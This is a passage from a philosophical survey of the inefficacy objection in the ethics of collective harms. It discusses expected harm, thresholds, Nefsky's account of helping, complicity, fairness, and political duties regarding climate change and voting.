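Broome measures the expected harm by the social cost of carbon, an economic estimate of the damage that one more tonne of carbon does to people now and in the future. Bakshi objects that this assumes what Broome needs to prove. In one model used for such estimates, economists compare two futures that differ only by a billion tonnes of carbon emitted in 2001, then divide the extra damage by a billion. Someone who believes that single drives are harmless can accept that a billion tonnes do great damage and still reject the division.

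Bakshi is right that the division needs an argument, but Kagan has already given one. If a driver has no idea where any thresholds fall within the billion tonnes, the expected effect of her share is the average effect. This use of the social cost of carbon therefore requires the same assumption as the chicken calculation. The assumption is easier to defend if harm increases steadily with emissions. Broome (2024) says in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* that he argued this in an earlier reply to critics. He holds that the harm done by cumulative emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity.

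Other critics doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to these effects. *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* quotes G. Betz's advice to admit the full extent of our ignorance and not "simply make up the numbers". This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but treating the expected harm as zero also means making up a number.

Bakshi also presses the last section's objection about breathing. He argues that Broome would have to tell us to skip a breath whenever we can do so without ill effect. Bakshi knows that the carbon in our breath came from plants, but he thinks Broome can't appeal to this fact, because Broome considers only whether an emission has expected harm. This seems mistaken, because where the carbon came from affects how much greenhouse gas the atmosphere ends up with, and so affects the expected harm.

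He also objects that staying at home changes the weather too, so that people do expected harm whether or not they drive. But expected harm is a comparison between options, so driving and staying at home can't each have worse prospects than the other.

Bakshi's most interesting objection concerns offsetting, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as one has put in. In his 2012 book *Climate Matters*, Broome argues that people have a duty of justice to offset all their emissions. He says that emitting a tonne and offsetting it is exactly as good for the climate as not emitting it, if the offset is genuine. But an offset does not return the weather to what it would have been without the emission. Suppose someone goes for a drive on Sunday and pays for a tree on Monday. If Broome is right about chaos, the drive still changes which typhoons form, and so does the planting.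 Some people will die who would have lived if she had stayed at home. Bakshi concludes that only an offset that instantly removed the very molecules she emitted would be consistent with Broome's argument, and such an offset is impossible.

However, an offset can cancel the expected harm of a drive, even though the weather will still differ from what it would have been without the drive. Broome can therefore defend offsetting if his case against the drive rests only on expected harm. But in *Climate Matters* he goes further and says that people who offset can avoid causing harm to others. On his own account of the atmosphere, they cause some deaths and prevent others. If a driver owes justice to each person separately, saving one stranger does not make up for killing another. But someone who goes for a walk also causes some deaths and prevents others, and nobody thinks that walking is unjust.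 Broome would do better to say that justice forbids people to increase the expected harm to others, and that a genuine offset keeps them from doing so.

### When no single drop seems able to matter

So far, the argument has relied on thresholds, or at least on risks that rise a little with each contribution. Drops of Water seems to have neither. If one more drop can never change how a thirsty man feels, the chance that a pint will relieve anyone's pain is zero, and so is its expected benefit. Kagan accepts that cases like this would defeat his argument, but he replies that they can't exist.

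He uses Parfit's thousand torturers, each of whom now controls one switch on a machine. At setting 0 the victim feels nothing, and if asked whether he is in pain he says "no". At setting 1,000 he is in agony and says "yes". If every setting felt the same as the one before, the victim would have to give the same answer at setting 1 as at 0, the same at 2 as at 1, and so on, until he said "no" in agony. At least one setting must therefore feel different from the one before.

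The change may be slight. The victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Settings 66 and 67 might feel the same to him when he compares them directly, even though 67 feels different from no current at all and 66 does not. Kagan concludes that all such cases involve thresholds. Each torturer risks crossing one, and each pint of water has some chance of easing someone's thirst.

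People who claim that a drop never matters face the sorites paradox described in the first section. If no drop ever ends a man's terrible suffering, it seems that a full pint can't end it either. But if some drop does end it, there seems to be an exact point at which terrible suffering stops, which is also hard to believe.

Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011. According to Zach Barnett's *No Free Lunch* (2018), she distinguishes two readings of arguments like Kagan's. On the first, the argument is that a series of harmless steps can't add up to a harm. Nefsky says that this treats the sorites as a straightforward proof that there are no vague boundaries. Similar reasoning would prove that the loss of one particular hair makes a man bald. The second reading relies on the victim's reports of his pain, and she asks why every change in those reports must reflect a change in the pain itself.

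Kagan thinks it must, because the victim is directly reporting how he feels. But Kagan accepts that the victim may answer differently on different occasions at the same setting, so Nefsky has some reason to doubt that the reports are such a precise guide. Kagan also admits in a footnote that he has not solved the sorites paradox. At most, his argument shows that some step makes a perceptible difference, and an extra grain can perceptibly change a pile of sand without turning it into a heap. That might still be enough in the case of pain, since it is bad for pain to get perceptibly worse whether or not it crosses a boundary we have a word for.

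Barnett tries to show that a drop can matter without relying on a sorites series or on what people say. He first imagines ten thousand thirsty travellers and 5,000 pints of water, shared out in the best possible way. If a drop never matters, we can take one from everybody who has any, without making them worse off, and give the resulting half-pint or more to someone who needs it. This would improve on the best possible distribution, which is absurd. Barnett concedes that an opponent could deny that there is a best distribution, so he offers a second argument.

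The travellers come to a staircase with ten thousand steps. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Before anyone drinks, the traveller on step 1 proposes moving to the top while everyone else moves down a step. The others would each lose one drop. If a drop never matters, none of them would suffer more and she would suffer much less, so the total suffering would fall. But there would still be one traveller on each step, so if they all feel thirst the same way, the total should be the same as before. They could also repeat the move until everyone was back where they started, and each move would supposedly have reduced their total suffering.

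The staircase also suggests how much a drop matters. If the move leaves total suffering unchanged, the 9,999 lost drops together must do as much harm as the one large gain does good. The average drop therefore does about a ten-thousandth of the good of a pint. This is Kagan's result, and it needs a similar assumption here. In Drops of Water, all the men have the same amount to drink, so a pint moves them all from the same step to the next, and some steps may matter more than others. Someone who doesn't know how full the cart is can only go by the average.

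Hedden also argues that if each outcome in a series is exactly as good as the one before, the last can't be worse than the first, because if one outcome is exactly as good as a second, and the second is exactly as good as a third, the first is exactly as good as the third. But Hedden denies that this makes every collective harm a threshold case, because two outcomes may be on a par, meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't exactly equal. For example, a woman may think that neither law nor music is the better career for her. A slightly higher salary in law may not change that, although it would if the two careers were exactly equal.

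If neighbouring outcomes in Drops of Water are on a par, ten thousand pints can do a lot of good even though no single pint makes things better. Parity might also answer Barnett's staircase. The travellers who moved down would be neither worse off nor exactly as well off as before, so their many small losses might balance the one large gain. Hedden argues that, on one attractive theory of how to choose between options that are on a par, consequentialists can still condemn a person who doesn't do her part. But consequentialists then need that theory as well as the appeal to expected harm.

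Mattias Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is false. He turns to theories of vagueness to settle the dispute, and the choice of theory matters. According to the epistemic theory, a vague word such as "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. If "terrible suffering" has one too, some drop crosses it. But that drop may do no more good than the one before, so an exact boundary for the term would not prove that one drop greatly changes the suffering.

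In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) tries to explain why people have reason not to contribute to a collective harm without assuming that any single act is decisive. In his example, a beautiful lawn will be ruined if enough people take a shortcut across it. One crossing makes no visible difference, but it brings the lawn closer to ruin. He thinks this is a reason to walk around as long as the lawn's ruin and its survival are both possible. This is no longer an appeal to expected harm, since the reason doesn't depend on any chance that one crossing will decide what happens to the lawn.

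### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky has another objection, which applies even if every drive has some chance of doing harm. She imagines two people. Ms. Lavish has an indoor swimming pool, gas heat lamps on her roof deck and a gas-guzzling SUV. She often flies away on holiday, drives to the grocery store down the street and goes for a drive most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and gets around mostly on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. She keeps her grandmother's old car for an occasional hike in the woods an hour away, and she last travelled two years ago, when she flew to Italy.

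Nefsky thinks that Lavish clearly shouldn't live like this, given the facts about climate change, and that Green just as clearly does nothing wrong by driving to the woods. She argues that expected harm can't support both judgments. If the expected harm of a drive is too small to outweigh the pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday. If it is large enough, Green's drive is wrong too, because we can suppose that the two trips produce the same emissions and pleasure, and that the two women have equally good alternatives.

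The view still implies that Green acts wrongly when she drives to her hike, even if Lavish acts wrongly far more often. A defender might reply that Green's drive gives more pleasure because it is a rare treat. Nefsky answers that Lavish's drive may be more enjoyable because it is a familiar ritual. She also thinks it is permissible for Green to drive even if the hike means little to her and she could reach the same trail by a two-hour bus ride.

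Chappell had answered a related argument in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020). Nefsky imagines a thousand torturers with a single victim, where each torturer's expected harm is a fifth of a barely perceptible increase in pain and each gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. The appeal to expected harm seems to permit all of them to take part. Chappell replies that even a tiny increase in pain could easily outweigh a massage if it lasted for decades. And if each massage is worth more than the pain that comes with it, then all the massages together are worth more than all the pain. We may still object to torturing one person for the sake of many small pleasures, but not because each torturer makes too little difference.

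The same arithmetic applies to Lavish. If her year of Sunday drives does more expected harm than good, the average drive does too, so we can't condemn the year for its expected harm while excusing every drive in it. But if the year does more expected good than harm, expected harm gives us no reason to condemn her drives at all. Nefsky could then say that they are wrong for some other reason.

Green remains a problem for this view, though Nefsky admits that her example probably won't persuade anyone who already thinks that we should always maximise expected value. They can say that Green has the same reason to leave the car at home as Lavish does, and that Lavish disregards it much more often. They also don't have to call Green's drive wrong, since Kagan himself says only that consequentialism condemns acts with negative expected value and leaves open whether it forbids them. Offsetting would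 also make the theory less demanding. If Green can cheaply buy an offset that works, she can cancel the expected harm and still go hiking, although Lavish can do the same every Sunday.

Nefsky thinks the trouble comes from looking for something that makes each emission wrong unless a strong enough reason favours it. She believes the same problem arises if we condemn emissions for making people complicit in a harmful practice, since Green takes part in the practice whenever she drives. Nefsky would rather say that people have an obligation to keep their emissions low enough over time, which Green fulfils and Lavish does not.

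## The view that taking part counts even if it changes nothing

Nefsky's own answer to the inefficacy objection is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it (*How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, 2017). If she is right, the woman in Drops of Water has a reason to add her pint even if no single pint eases anyone's thirst.

Elections illustrate her point. When a candidate wins by thousands of votes, no single vote changes the result, but each vote for the winner is part of the cause because together they elected the candidate. But an act can be part of a cause and still be a waste of effort. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo retells Nefsky's example of a driver whose parking meter is paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. She adds more coins anyway. The police see a time past six on the meter and leave her car alone, so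 the coins are part of the reason she gets no ticket. But there was never any chance that she would get a ticket for not adding them.

The test Nefsky draws from such cases applies to any type of act that could be part of what causes an outcome. An act of that type could help if, at the time, the outcome might occur, the outcome might not occur, and a possible reason for its not occurring is, at least in part, that there are too few acts of that type. The extra coins don't meet the last condition. The pint meets all three, since the men may stay thirsty because too few people pour in water. Driving less meets them too, as long as the severity of climate change depends on what people do.

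Someone who raises the inefficacy objection will ask what use it is to bring the men one drop closer to relief if they would suffer just as much without it. Nefsky answers that the act makes progress towards an outcome that is still undecided. Gunnemyr's example of a lawn that each shortcut brings closer to ruin rests on a similar idea.

Fanciullo doubts that Nefsky's conditions identify a reason to act. He imagines a variant of Drops of Water in which nobody else has any water, but a machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or nothing. The men are as likely to get enough water as in the original case. Adding a pint seems pointless, because it will either join 9,999 others or give each man a single drop. Yet the men may stay thirsty because too little water went into the cart, so Nefsky's conditions seem to support adding the pint as much as they do in the original case.

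She could reply that the conditions concern a shortage of acts, and that a machine doesn't act. Fanciullo then replaces the single machine with 9,999 small ones, each as likely to add a pint as the person it replaces. The reply now implies that a person has a reason to pour alongside 9,999 people but none alongside 9,999 machines, even if everyone else on Earth were in the desert and would die without the water. That is hard to believe, since the pint makes the same contribution in both cases.

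It would be better to count contributions of roughly a pint, whether from people or machines. The small machines would then meet the conditions, while the single machine arguably would not, because its success doesn't depend on how many separate pints arrive. This fits Fanciullo's reactions fairly well, as he finds the case for pouring only somewhat weaker with 9,999 machines than with 9,999 people. The appeal to expected harm also treats the single machine differently. With thousands of independent contributors, one more drop could come at any of many points, but with the single machine it will be either the first drop or the last, neither of which necessarily does an average amount of good.

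In another of Fanciullo's cases, the other people with water don't intend to give it away, but the floor is slippery, and as they step up to say so they may fall and spill their pints into the cart. Nefsky's conditions support pouring here too, since the spills are still acts of adding water, but Fanciullo thinks the reason to pour is weaker than in Drops of Water. He concludes that if it matters who or what the other contributors are, it matters because of their intentions, and that adding the word "intentional" to the conditions would not explain why intentions matter.

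He admits that this is an appeal to intuition, and others may not share it. Spilled water relieves thirst as well as donated water does. If the others' intentions matter, it is probably because they make the pouring a joint effort, which a person can join or shirk. That would be a different kind of reason from how much a pint helps.

### Doing one's part

Parfit suggested that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Each of his thousand torturers would then act wrongly, because their thousand turns of the dial together cause agony. Nefsky asks what puts an act in the set. If one turn makes no difference to the pain, the torturer can deny that it belongs among the acts that cause the pain. Parfit proposed further principles to settle which acts belong, but he later admitted that they exclude the acts he wanted to include.

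Christopher Kutz developed a fuller account in *Complicity* (2000). Complicity is the responsibility a person bears for a harm because he took part in what a group did. According to Kutz, people take part when they act intending to do their part in a shared project. Nefsky gives the example of friends building a sandcastle, where someone who fills a bucket to wet the sand is helping to build it, but someone who fills a bucket to pour over a friend's head is not. For Kutz, everyone who takes part is an "inclusive" author of what the group does and can say "we did it", so each is accountable even for results he did not affect. In one of his examples, a man ruins a flower bed by spreading a picnic blanket on it while his friend is fetching the drinks. The friend didn't touch the flowers, but it was his picnic too, so he may owe the gardener an apology.

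Someone who knowingly joins in torture seems implicated in it even if the victim would have suffered just as much without them. Kutz's account captures this, which we miss if we look only at the difference each person makes. Nefsky herself thinks that even the last torturer has some reason not to turn the dial, although the full harm is already inevitable by then.

However, the friend at the picnic did nothing wrong, so being accountable in Kutz's sense doesn't imply that one should have acted differently. Kutz's defenders can reply that the friend had no reason to expect any damage, whereas a torturer can foresee the pain and should not take part. Nefsky expects people to disagree about whether this kind of authorship can make an act wrong if the act adds nothing to the harm.

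It is also unclear how the account applies to climate change, because drivers do not share a project of warming the planet. Kutz calls such harms unstructured. One could argue instead that people who drive less to limit the damage are joining a beneficial project. That gives people a reason to join, but it does not make someone who goes for a drive complicit in the harm.

Nefsky's main objection, which is more basic, is that doing one's part seems to be a reason to act only if we have already assumed that the act helps. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem. Suppose we tell the woman with the pint to pour because she would be doing her part in relieving the men's thirst. She already wants to relieve it, but she hesitates because the pint seems useless for that purpose. If it is useless, she can't see how pouring it would be doing her part. Similarly, someone who gets fifty dollars for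 turning the torturers' dial one notch can say that she means only to earn the money without harming anyone.

Kutz sometimes allows that a person's part can be expressive, as when voting expresses membership of a political community. Pouring might then count as the woman's part because it expresses solidarity with the thirsty men. But she could express the same solidarity by holding up a banner, and keep her water. Nefsky calls this the disconnect problem. We wanted a reason to do the kind of thing that would relieve the men's thirst if enough people did it, and holding up banners would not relieve it however many people joined in.

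### A quarter in the vending machine

In 2020, Jan Willem Wieland and R. van Oeveren proposed a simpler account meant to avoid both problems. They borrow Kagan's idea of an underlying dimension, a quantity that people add to and that does good or harm once there is enough of it. In Drops of Water it is the water in the cart, and in climate change it is the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. As Nefsky explains their view, anyone who adds to this quantity takes part in what the group brings about, whatever she intends. She has a reason to take part if the group benefits people and a reason not to if it harms them.

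For climate change, this account improves on Kutz's because it covers drivers who share no project. It also rules out the banner, which adds no water to the cart. The account at first included merely possible groups, which Nefsky thinks goes too far. If everyone in a city walked down the same quiet street at once, people would be crushed, but that is no reason for one person to avoid the street today. Wieland has since revised the account to exclude merely possible groups.

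Nefsky tests the rest of the view with an imaginary vending machine. Three walkers meet two starving hikers who have no money. A nearby machine sells granola bars for four dollars each and doesn't give change. When someone presses the button, it drops as many bars as the money inside will buy. The first walker has a five-dollar bill, the second has a ten-dollar bill, and the third has only a quarter. The five dollars alone would buy one bar, the ten dollars alone would buy two, and both together would buy three. Adding the quarter would not change any of these numbers.

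The quarter does add to the money in the machine, which is the underlying dimension here, so according to Wieland and van Oeveren the third walker has a moral reason to put it in. This is very hard to accept. He might like to feel he had chipped in, but he isn't morally required to make such gestures. If he were, Nefsky argues, a fourth walker with no money would also be required to ask if he could hold the bars for a moment before the hikers ate them.

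She adds a case in which the group is doing harm. Two villains are opening the locks on a canal to drown a man who is wading in it and can't swim. A bystander gets in to save him, and her body raises the water by an imperceptible and harmless amount. On the simple account, the bystander is taking part in the drowning and so has a reason to stay out, though the chance of saving him may outweigh it. But she isn't taking part in any sense that matters.

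Nefsky thinks that adding to the quantity seems important in Drops of Water only because we tacitly assume that more water in the cart helps. So the superfluity problem returns in a slightly different form. The disconnect problem also returns, because the woman could take part by pouring in a single drop and keeping the rest. Wieland and van Oeveren accept that adding a little makes someone a participant just as much as adding a lot does.

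They could instead say that people who add more take part to a greater degree. Nefsky replies that this isn't always so, since someone who stretches out across two seats at a symphony doesn't take part in the event any more than someone in one seat. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, use the vending machine to raise another difficulty. Suppose the other two put in their fifteen dollars, and the third walker receives quarters one at a time. The first three quarters buy nothing, but the fourth brings the total to sixteen dollars and buys another bar. His reason to contribute becomes much stronger when he has a full dollar, rather than growing steadily with each quarter.

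The single quarter is useless because we know exactly how much money is in the machine. If strangers had already put in an unknown number of quarters, one more might be enough to buy a bar, just as one more purchase might trigger the order in Kagan's chicken example. Most drivers know far less about the atmosphere than the walkers know about the machine. The example is good evidence that adding to a quantity doesn't matter in itself, but it doesn't show that a Sunday drive makes as little difference as the quarter.

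The simple account also gives people the same reason to cut their emissions whether or not doing so could still prevent harm. In Wieland's revised version, the reason gets stronger as the harm becomes more certain, so it is strongest when nothing can be done. Nefsky allows that this might be a good answer for the chemist George, whose refusal would prevent nothing. But it is a strange answer for people who want to know why they should help prevent a harm while they still can.

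### Fairness, integrity and virtue

Garrett Cullity appeals to fairness. If a group ought to relieve the men's thirst and most of its members give up their water, it seems unfair for one of them to keep his pint as a refreshing drink. Jonathan Glover had already objected to arguments of this kind. If six people can push a car up a hill and two others stand by, the six have to push harder, but when someone stays home instead of voting, the other voters don't have to do any more. Nefsky thinks this misses Cullity's point that it is wrong to leave others to meet an obligation you share with them, even if they don't have to do more as a result. But she points out that, on Cullity's view, there is no unfairness until other people have begun, so his view can't explain why the first person to reach an empty cart should pour.

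She also thinks fairness faces the superfluity problem. In her version of Glover's example, one of the people by the car, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. His pushing won't move the car any faster or make the work easier for the others. Fairness may require him to do something useful instead, but a useless push can't be his share of the work. If a single pint is just as useless, pouring it isn't a fair share either. Giving up the water would at least leave its owner no better off than those who gave theirs, but he could achieve that by pouring it onto the sand.

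In a footnote, Nefsky considers thousands of people like Small, who could move the car if most of them pushed. She agrees that each would then have a reason to push, and takes this to suggest that their pushes aren't useless. A defender of fairness could say the example instead shows that a push can be someone's fair share even if it makes no difference to the car. The example doesn't settle which of them is right.

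Christian Baatz regards emissions as a scarce good that we should divide fairly, because people can emit only so much more carbon dioxide without causing dangerous warming. Affluent people in rich countries use much more than an equal share, which gives them a reason to cut back. This avoids the disconnect problem, since protesting doesn't bring anyone's emissions down to a fair share. The superfluity problem is harder to answer. If someone enforced the limit, a driver who used too much would leave less for others. Without enforcement, the extra emissions mostly add to the total, so whether they make anyone worse off depends on the harm they do.

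Marion Hourdequin argues from integrity that someone who thinks climate change is a grave wrong and presses the government to stop it should bring her own life into line with that commitment. This challenges Sinnott-Armstrong's suggestion that a person can campaign for climate policy and still go for a drive on Sunday. But it isn't obviously inconsistent to want a law that cuts everyone's emissions while believing that cutting one's own would achieve nothing. The campaigner is clearly inconsistent only if she also thinks that individual drives do harm. If the worry is that her driving will make people less likely to listen to her, the objection is about the effects of her driving.

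Ronald Sandler thinks that environmental ethicists should pay more attention to character because so many environmental problems involve acts with negligible effects. Throwing litter from a car or walking across a prairie that others are restoring may be incompatible with good character even if nobody can show that it does any harm. Jamieson has similarly appealed to respect for nature. Nefsky replies that a virtuous person isn't wasteful. If a pint won't help anyone, giving it away is foolish rather than generous, and keeping it isn't greedy. She raises the same objection to Kant's argument that nobody could rationally want everyone to refuse to help people in need. The woman with the pint isn't refusing to help anyone if her pint wouldn't help.

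This reply is more convincing about generosity and compassion than about moderation. Compassion aims to relieve suffering, so a compassionate person has no special reason to pour in a useless pint. But we might admire someone who takes no more than she needs even when her restraint benefits nobody. Moderation would also rule out harmless luxuries, though, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with emitting greenhouse gas in particular.

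Many people still feel that frivolous emissions are wrong, and they can defend this view without deciding which of these accounts is correct. They can appeal to the principle that we ought not to do something if there is a significant moral reason against it and no sufficiently weighty moral reason for it. Someone who leaves a light on in an empty room gains nothing, so any significant moral reason to save energy makes this wrong. Even Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, who reject a moral requirement not to joyguzzle, don't deny that there is a moral reason against it. And if people who save fuel deserve praise, as Sinnott-Armstrong thinks, there is presumably a significant reason to save it.

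In response to this argument, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong would have to explain why the reason against emitting never becomes a requirement, even when there is almost no reason to emit. But the argument's principle leaves little room for acts that are good without being obligatory. The argument also works only if the reason against emitting is significant. If fairness, complicity and virtue all depend on refraining doing some good, listing all three doesn't make the case stronger. Saving energy can also take effort, since breaking a habit requires attention and people have many wasteful habits.

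### How strong the reason is

One of Nefsky's objections to the appeal to expected harm is that even if it gives people a reason to act, that reason may be too weak to matter. Her own account faces the same difficulty, although it applies more widely because it doesn't require any single act to have a chance of crossing a threshold. According to Nye and colleagues, she is inclined to think that the reason to help is stronger when the outcome is more important, the act contributes more and the chance of success is closer to 50%. Skipping a Sunday drive contributes very little. Laws and new technology may do much more to limit climate change than people choosing to drive less, and it is doubtful that enough people will choose to do so in time. If so, the pleasure of a drive could outweigh the reason to stay at home.

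If Nefsky insists that the mere possibility of helping is a strong reason to act, however small the contribution, then someone who appeals to expected harm seems able to say the same about the possibility of making a difference.

Her account may even face a version of the disconnect problem, because it depends on how we classify acts. If the relevant type of act is pouring water into the cart, adding a single drop counts. The men might stay thirsty for lack of such acts, so someone with a pint seems to have a reason to add a drop and keep the rest. If the type is pouring in a whole pint, adding nine-tenths of a pint does not count. Nye and colleagues suggest that her best reply is that there is some reason to make any contribution, and more reason to make a larger one. That reply requires a way to measure how much an act contributes.

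Alex Kaiserman offers two possible measures of an act's contribution to an outcome. A production measure looks at how large a part the act plays among the causes that together bring about the outcome. A dependence measure looks at how far the outcome depends on the act, which for someone deciding what to do means how much the act would raise the outcome's probability. The choice between these measures can matter a great deal. Suppose the better candidate for US president has an even chance of winning. On Nefsky's account, a vote for that candidate has a fifty per cent chance of helping to bring about the victory, but its chance of deciding the election might be one in sixty million.

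Nye and colleagues argue for dependence with the example of a worker who could help to form a union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. Three of her colleagues will come forward if a bill to increase childcare benefits passes and none will if it fails, and the bill has a fifty per cent chance of passing. Her joining cannot change the outcome, because she would be either a fourth organiser where three are enough or the only one where three are needed. The night shift needs four organisers. She has a fifty per cent chance of persuading three others to join her, so she has the same chance of making the difference between success and failure. Nefsky's conditions for helping seem to be satisfied on both shifts, since either attempt could succeed and either could fail for lack of organisers. But the worker clearly has more reason to choose the night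 shift.

Nye and colleagues conclude from comparisons like this that, other things being equal, the strength of a person's reason to contribute to a collective effort is proportional to the expected benefits of her contribution. They call this the proportionality requirement. The expected benefits here are the expected difference described in the first section.

The requirement allows things other than expected benefits to ground a reason. Someone who cares about fairness, virtue or helping can accept it by holding that an act is fairer, more virtuous or more helpful the more good we can expect from it. Nye and colleagues think that many people will find these ideas more persuasive than a tiny chance of deciding the outcome. They want to preserve that appeal while directing people's efforts to where they are most useful. For example, a supporter of the better candidate in a close election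 has much more reason to canvass than to criticise strangers on social media, even if both express her support equally well. If the better candidate for governor is far ahead and has plenty of volunteers, the supporter should probably help in a close local race instead, although the governor's election matters more. A view that considered only how much good a whole campaign could do would imply that she should work on the governor's campaign, even though it doesn't need her help.

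This is a good argument about how to choose between ways of helping, but it is less convincing as an account of why people should avoid taking part in harm. If the victim's agony is already inevitable, the last torturer's turn of the dial has no expected harm, so the requirement gives him no reason to refrain. Nye and colleagues can allow that he has some other reason, but they think reasons unrelated to an act's effects are much weaker. Anyone who thinks he has a strong reason to refuse, whatever the effects, will find this unsatisfactory. The requirement also does not settle whether a single pint has any expected benefit in Drops of Water, although Nye and colleagues think we can extend the method to vague benefits and probabilities.

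If the requirement is right, people who object to wasteful driving on grounds of fairness or character still need to know how much harm the driving does. They also need to compare giving it up with other things they could do for the climate. If someone could do more good by canvassing on Sunday for a candidate who would cut emissions, she has more reason to do that than to stay at home, even if she has to drive there.

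## The view that the individual's duty is political

Many philosophers think that political work such as canvassing is a person's first duty when it comes to climate change. Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, calls climate change the world's largest and most complex collective action problem. In such a problem, a group would do better if all its members held back, yet each member gains by carrying on. If only collective arrangements can stop the harm, a person should above all help to bring them about. Even Broome, who thinks every drive carries some expected harm, says that cuts on the required scale can come only from governments, in a passage quoted by Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*

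Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, explains that governments can give different people different tasks and divide the burdens among them, which is too complicated for an informal moral norm. More people obey a law than a norm, some because they respect its authority and others because they fear the penalty, and each can then be more confident that the rest will comply. These are good reasons to want governments to act, but they don't yet show that any particular person must try to bring that about, since one citizen has hardly more control over a government than over the atmosphere.

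### What the duty requires

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong tells environmentalists who have retreated to a mountain hut to come down and work for political candidates. He thinks it is better to enjoy Sunday drives while campaigning to make them illegal. Cripps (2020) points out in *Individual Climate Justice Duties* that advice like this gives people little guidance on what to do. They could vote, march, write to politicians, join the vegan movement or invest in renewable energy, and nobody can do everything.

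Cripps proposes a duty to work with other motivated people, without unreasonable sacrifice, to promote fair and effective global progress on climate change. On this view, a person should first work out how effort would ideally be divided among the groups already trying to help. They should then ask where their own skills and influence would be most useful, allow for how others will depart from the ideal, and change course as the facts change.

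Cripps illustrates this with fifty people stranded on an island the day before a storm. Twenty people on the mainland want to rescue them, enough to prepare both one big boat and several small ones. The big boat would probably work best, but in some weather only the small ones could make the crossing. A woman who is good at mending boats would naturally work on the big one, but if she sees that almost everyone else is already doing so, she should get ready to crew a small one. This is sensible advice for someone who can see what the others are doing, but it is much harder to follow when they are spread over thousands of organisations. Most people could at best ask which of the few groups they know is short of help.

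Maltais (2013), in *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, asks for much less. He argues that one argument for personal restraint depends on governments limiting emissions in time, which he thought unlikely. By the estimates he uses, humanity could emit about a trillion tonnes of carbon in total and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, and it had already emitted half of that. A tonne emitted before governments impose a limit uses up as much of this budget as a tonne emitted later. So if governments are going to impose a limit, people who emit freely in the meantime take more than their share and leave tighter limits for everyone else. But if nobody is going to keep to a budget, he argues, there are no fair shares of it to exceed.

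Maltais is also pessimistic about political work. If effective collective action probably won't come, most campaigning will be wasted, so morality can require only small sacrifices. Voting for the parties with the best climate policies meets this test. It takes little effort, it could work quickly if enough people did it, and the voter bears the burden of the policies only when everyone else has to bear it too. Maltais also thinks people must make any cuts in their emissions that require almost no sacrifice, and he accepts that some people will have to do far more if anything is to change.

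It is odd that people should owe less as the political outlook gets worse. A poor chance of success lowers the expected benefit of campaigning, but the harm at stake is so great that the benefit may still justify doing more than voting. Maltais acknowledges that if he has misjudged governments, heavy emitters may have to start cutting their emissions immediately.

Iris Marion Young also argued for a political duty, but on different grounds, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). One of her main examples is the clothing industry described in the first section. A court might blame the conditions on a factory owner who broke the law, but punishing him would leave in place the competition that pushes every owner the same way. Young's social connection model gives a share of responsibility to everyone whose actions help to keep the process going, including the people who buy the clothes. This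 responsibility is forward-looking. A shopper isn't guilty of what happened to the woman who sewed her shirt, but she ought to join with others to change the conditions, for instance by pressing retailers and governments. How much she should do depends on her power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act through existing groups. The workers share the responsibility too, because they have the most to gain.

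A political duty suits this example especially well, because a law that binds every factory removes the advantage a rival gains by paying less. An effective treaty would likewise stop both George and the chemist who would replace him. So the political view gives people something useful to do in replacement cases, where refusing alone may achieve nothing.

Cripps starts from a duty shared by the world's affluent people, who have no common organisation. In *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, Hormio (2017) denies that such a collection of people can have obligations, although its members may sometimes deserve blame. She thinks a person's main responsibility comes from belonging to bodies that can act, such as states and companies, and that it is greatest for people in key positions. On this view, the head of an energy company has far more responsibility than an ordinary voter,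 and some people may have more responsibility in their jobs than as voters.

### One vote in 60 million

Freiman objects that a single person's political action is usually as futile as a single person's restraint. A march would have had the same effect with one fewer marcher, and one vote almost never changes who wins. He takes no side on whether people must cut their emissions, but he argues that if futility excuses them from doing so, it also excuses them from promoting good climate policy.

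This is a problem for Sinnott-Armstrong, who rejected a series of principles that might forbid the Sunday drive. Freiman considers whether much the same principles could require voting. The harm principle doesn't, since someone who stays at home on election day isn't doing anything to anyone. Fairness might require her to vote rather than rely on the efforts of informed voters, but it would then seem to require her to contribute to clean air as well. Sinnott-Armstrong needs a principle that requires people to press their governments but still permits the drive.

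The most promising reply is to work out what a vote is worth. Freiman puts the chance of casting the deciding vote in an American presidential election at roughly one in 60 million, a figure he takes from a 2012 study by Andrew Gelman and colleagues. Suppose that the better candidate would leave each of 300 million Americans $100 better off than the other candidate would. The expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is

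(1/60,000,000) × $100 × 300,000,000 = $500.

In expectation, the voter does as much good as if she had given five people $100 each. Her own share of that $500 is less than two ten-thousandths of a cent and the rest goes to others, so the calculation gives her practically no reason to vote if she cares only about her own benefit. But it shows that a tiny chance of deciding an election can be a good reason to vote if enough people stand to gain.

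The $100 figure is invented, and estimating the real one is most of the difficulty. It has to be the average difference between having one candidate in office and the other, allowing for promises that Congress blocks or the winner drops. The odds are also an average, since a vote is much more likely to be decisive in a close state than in a safe one. The calculation also leaves out people in other countries, who matter a great deal for climate policy. If the better candidate's policies were worth only $10 to each of the more than seven billion people who live elsewhere, including them would add over $1,000 to the result.

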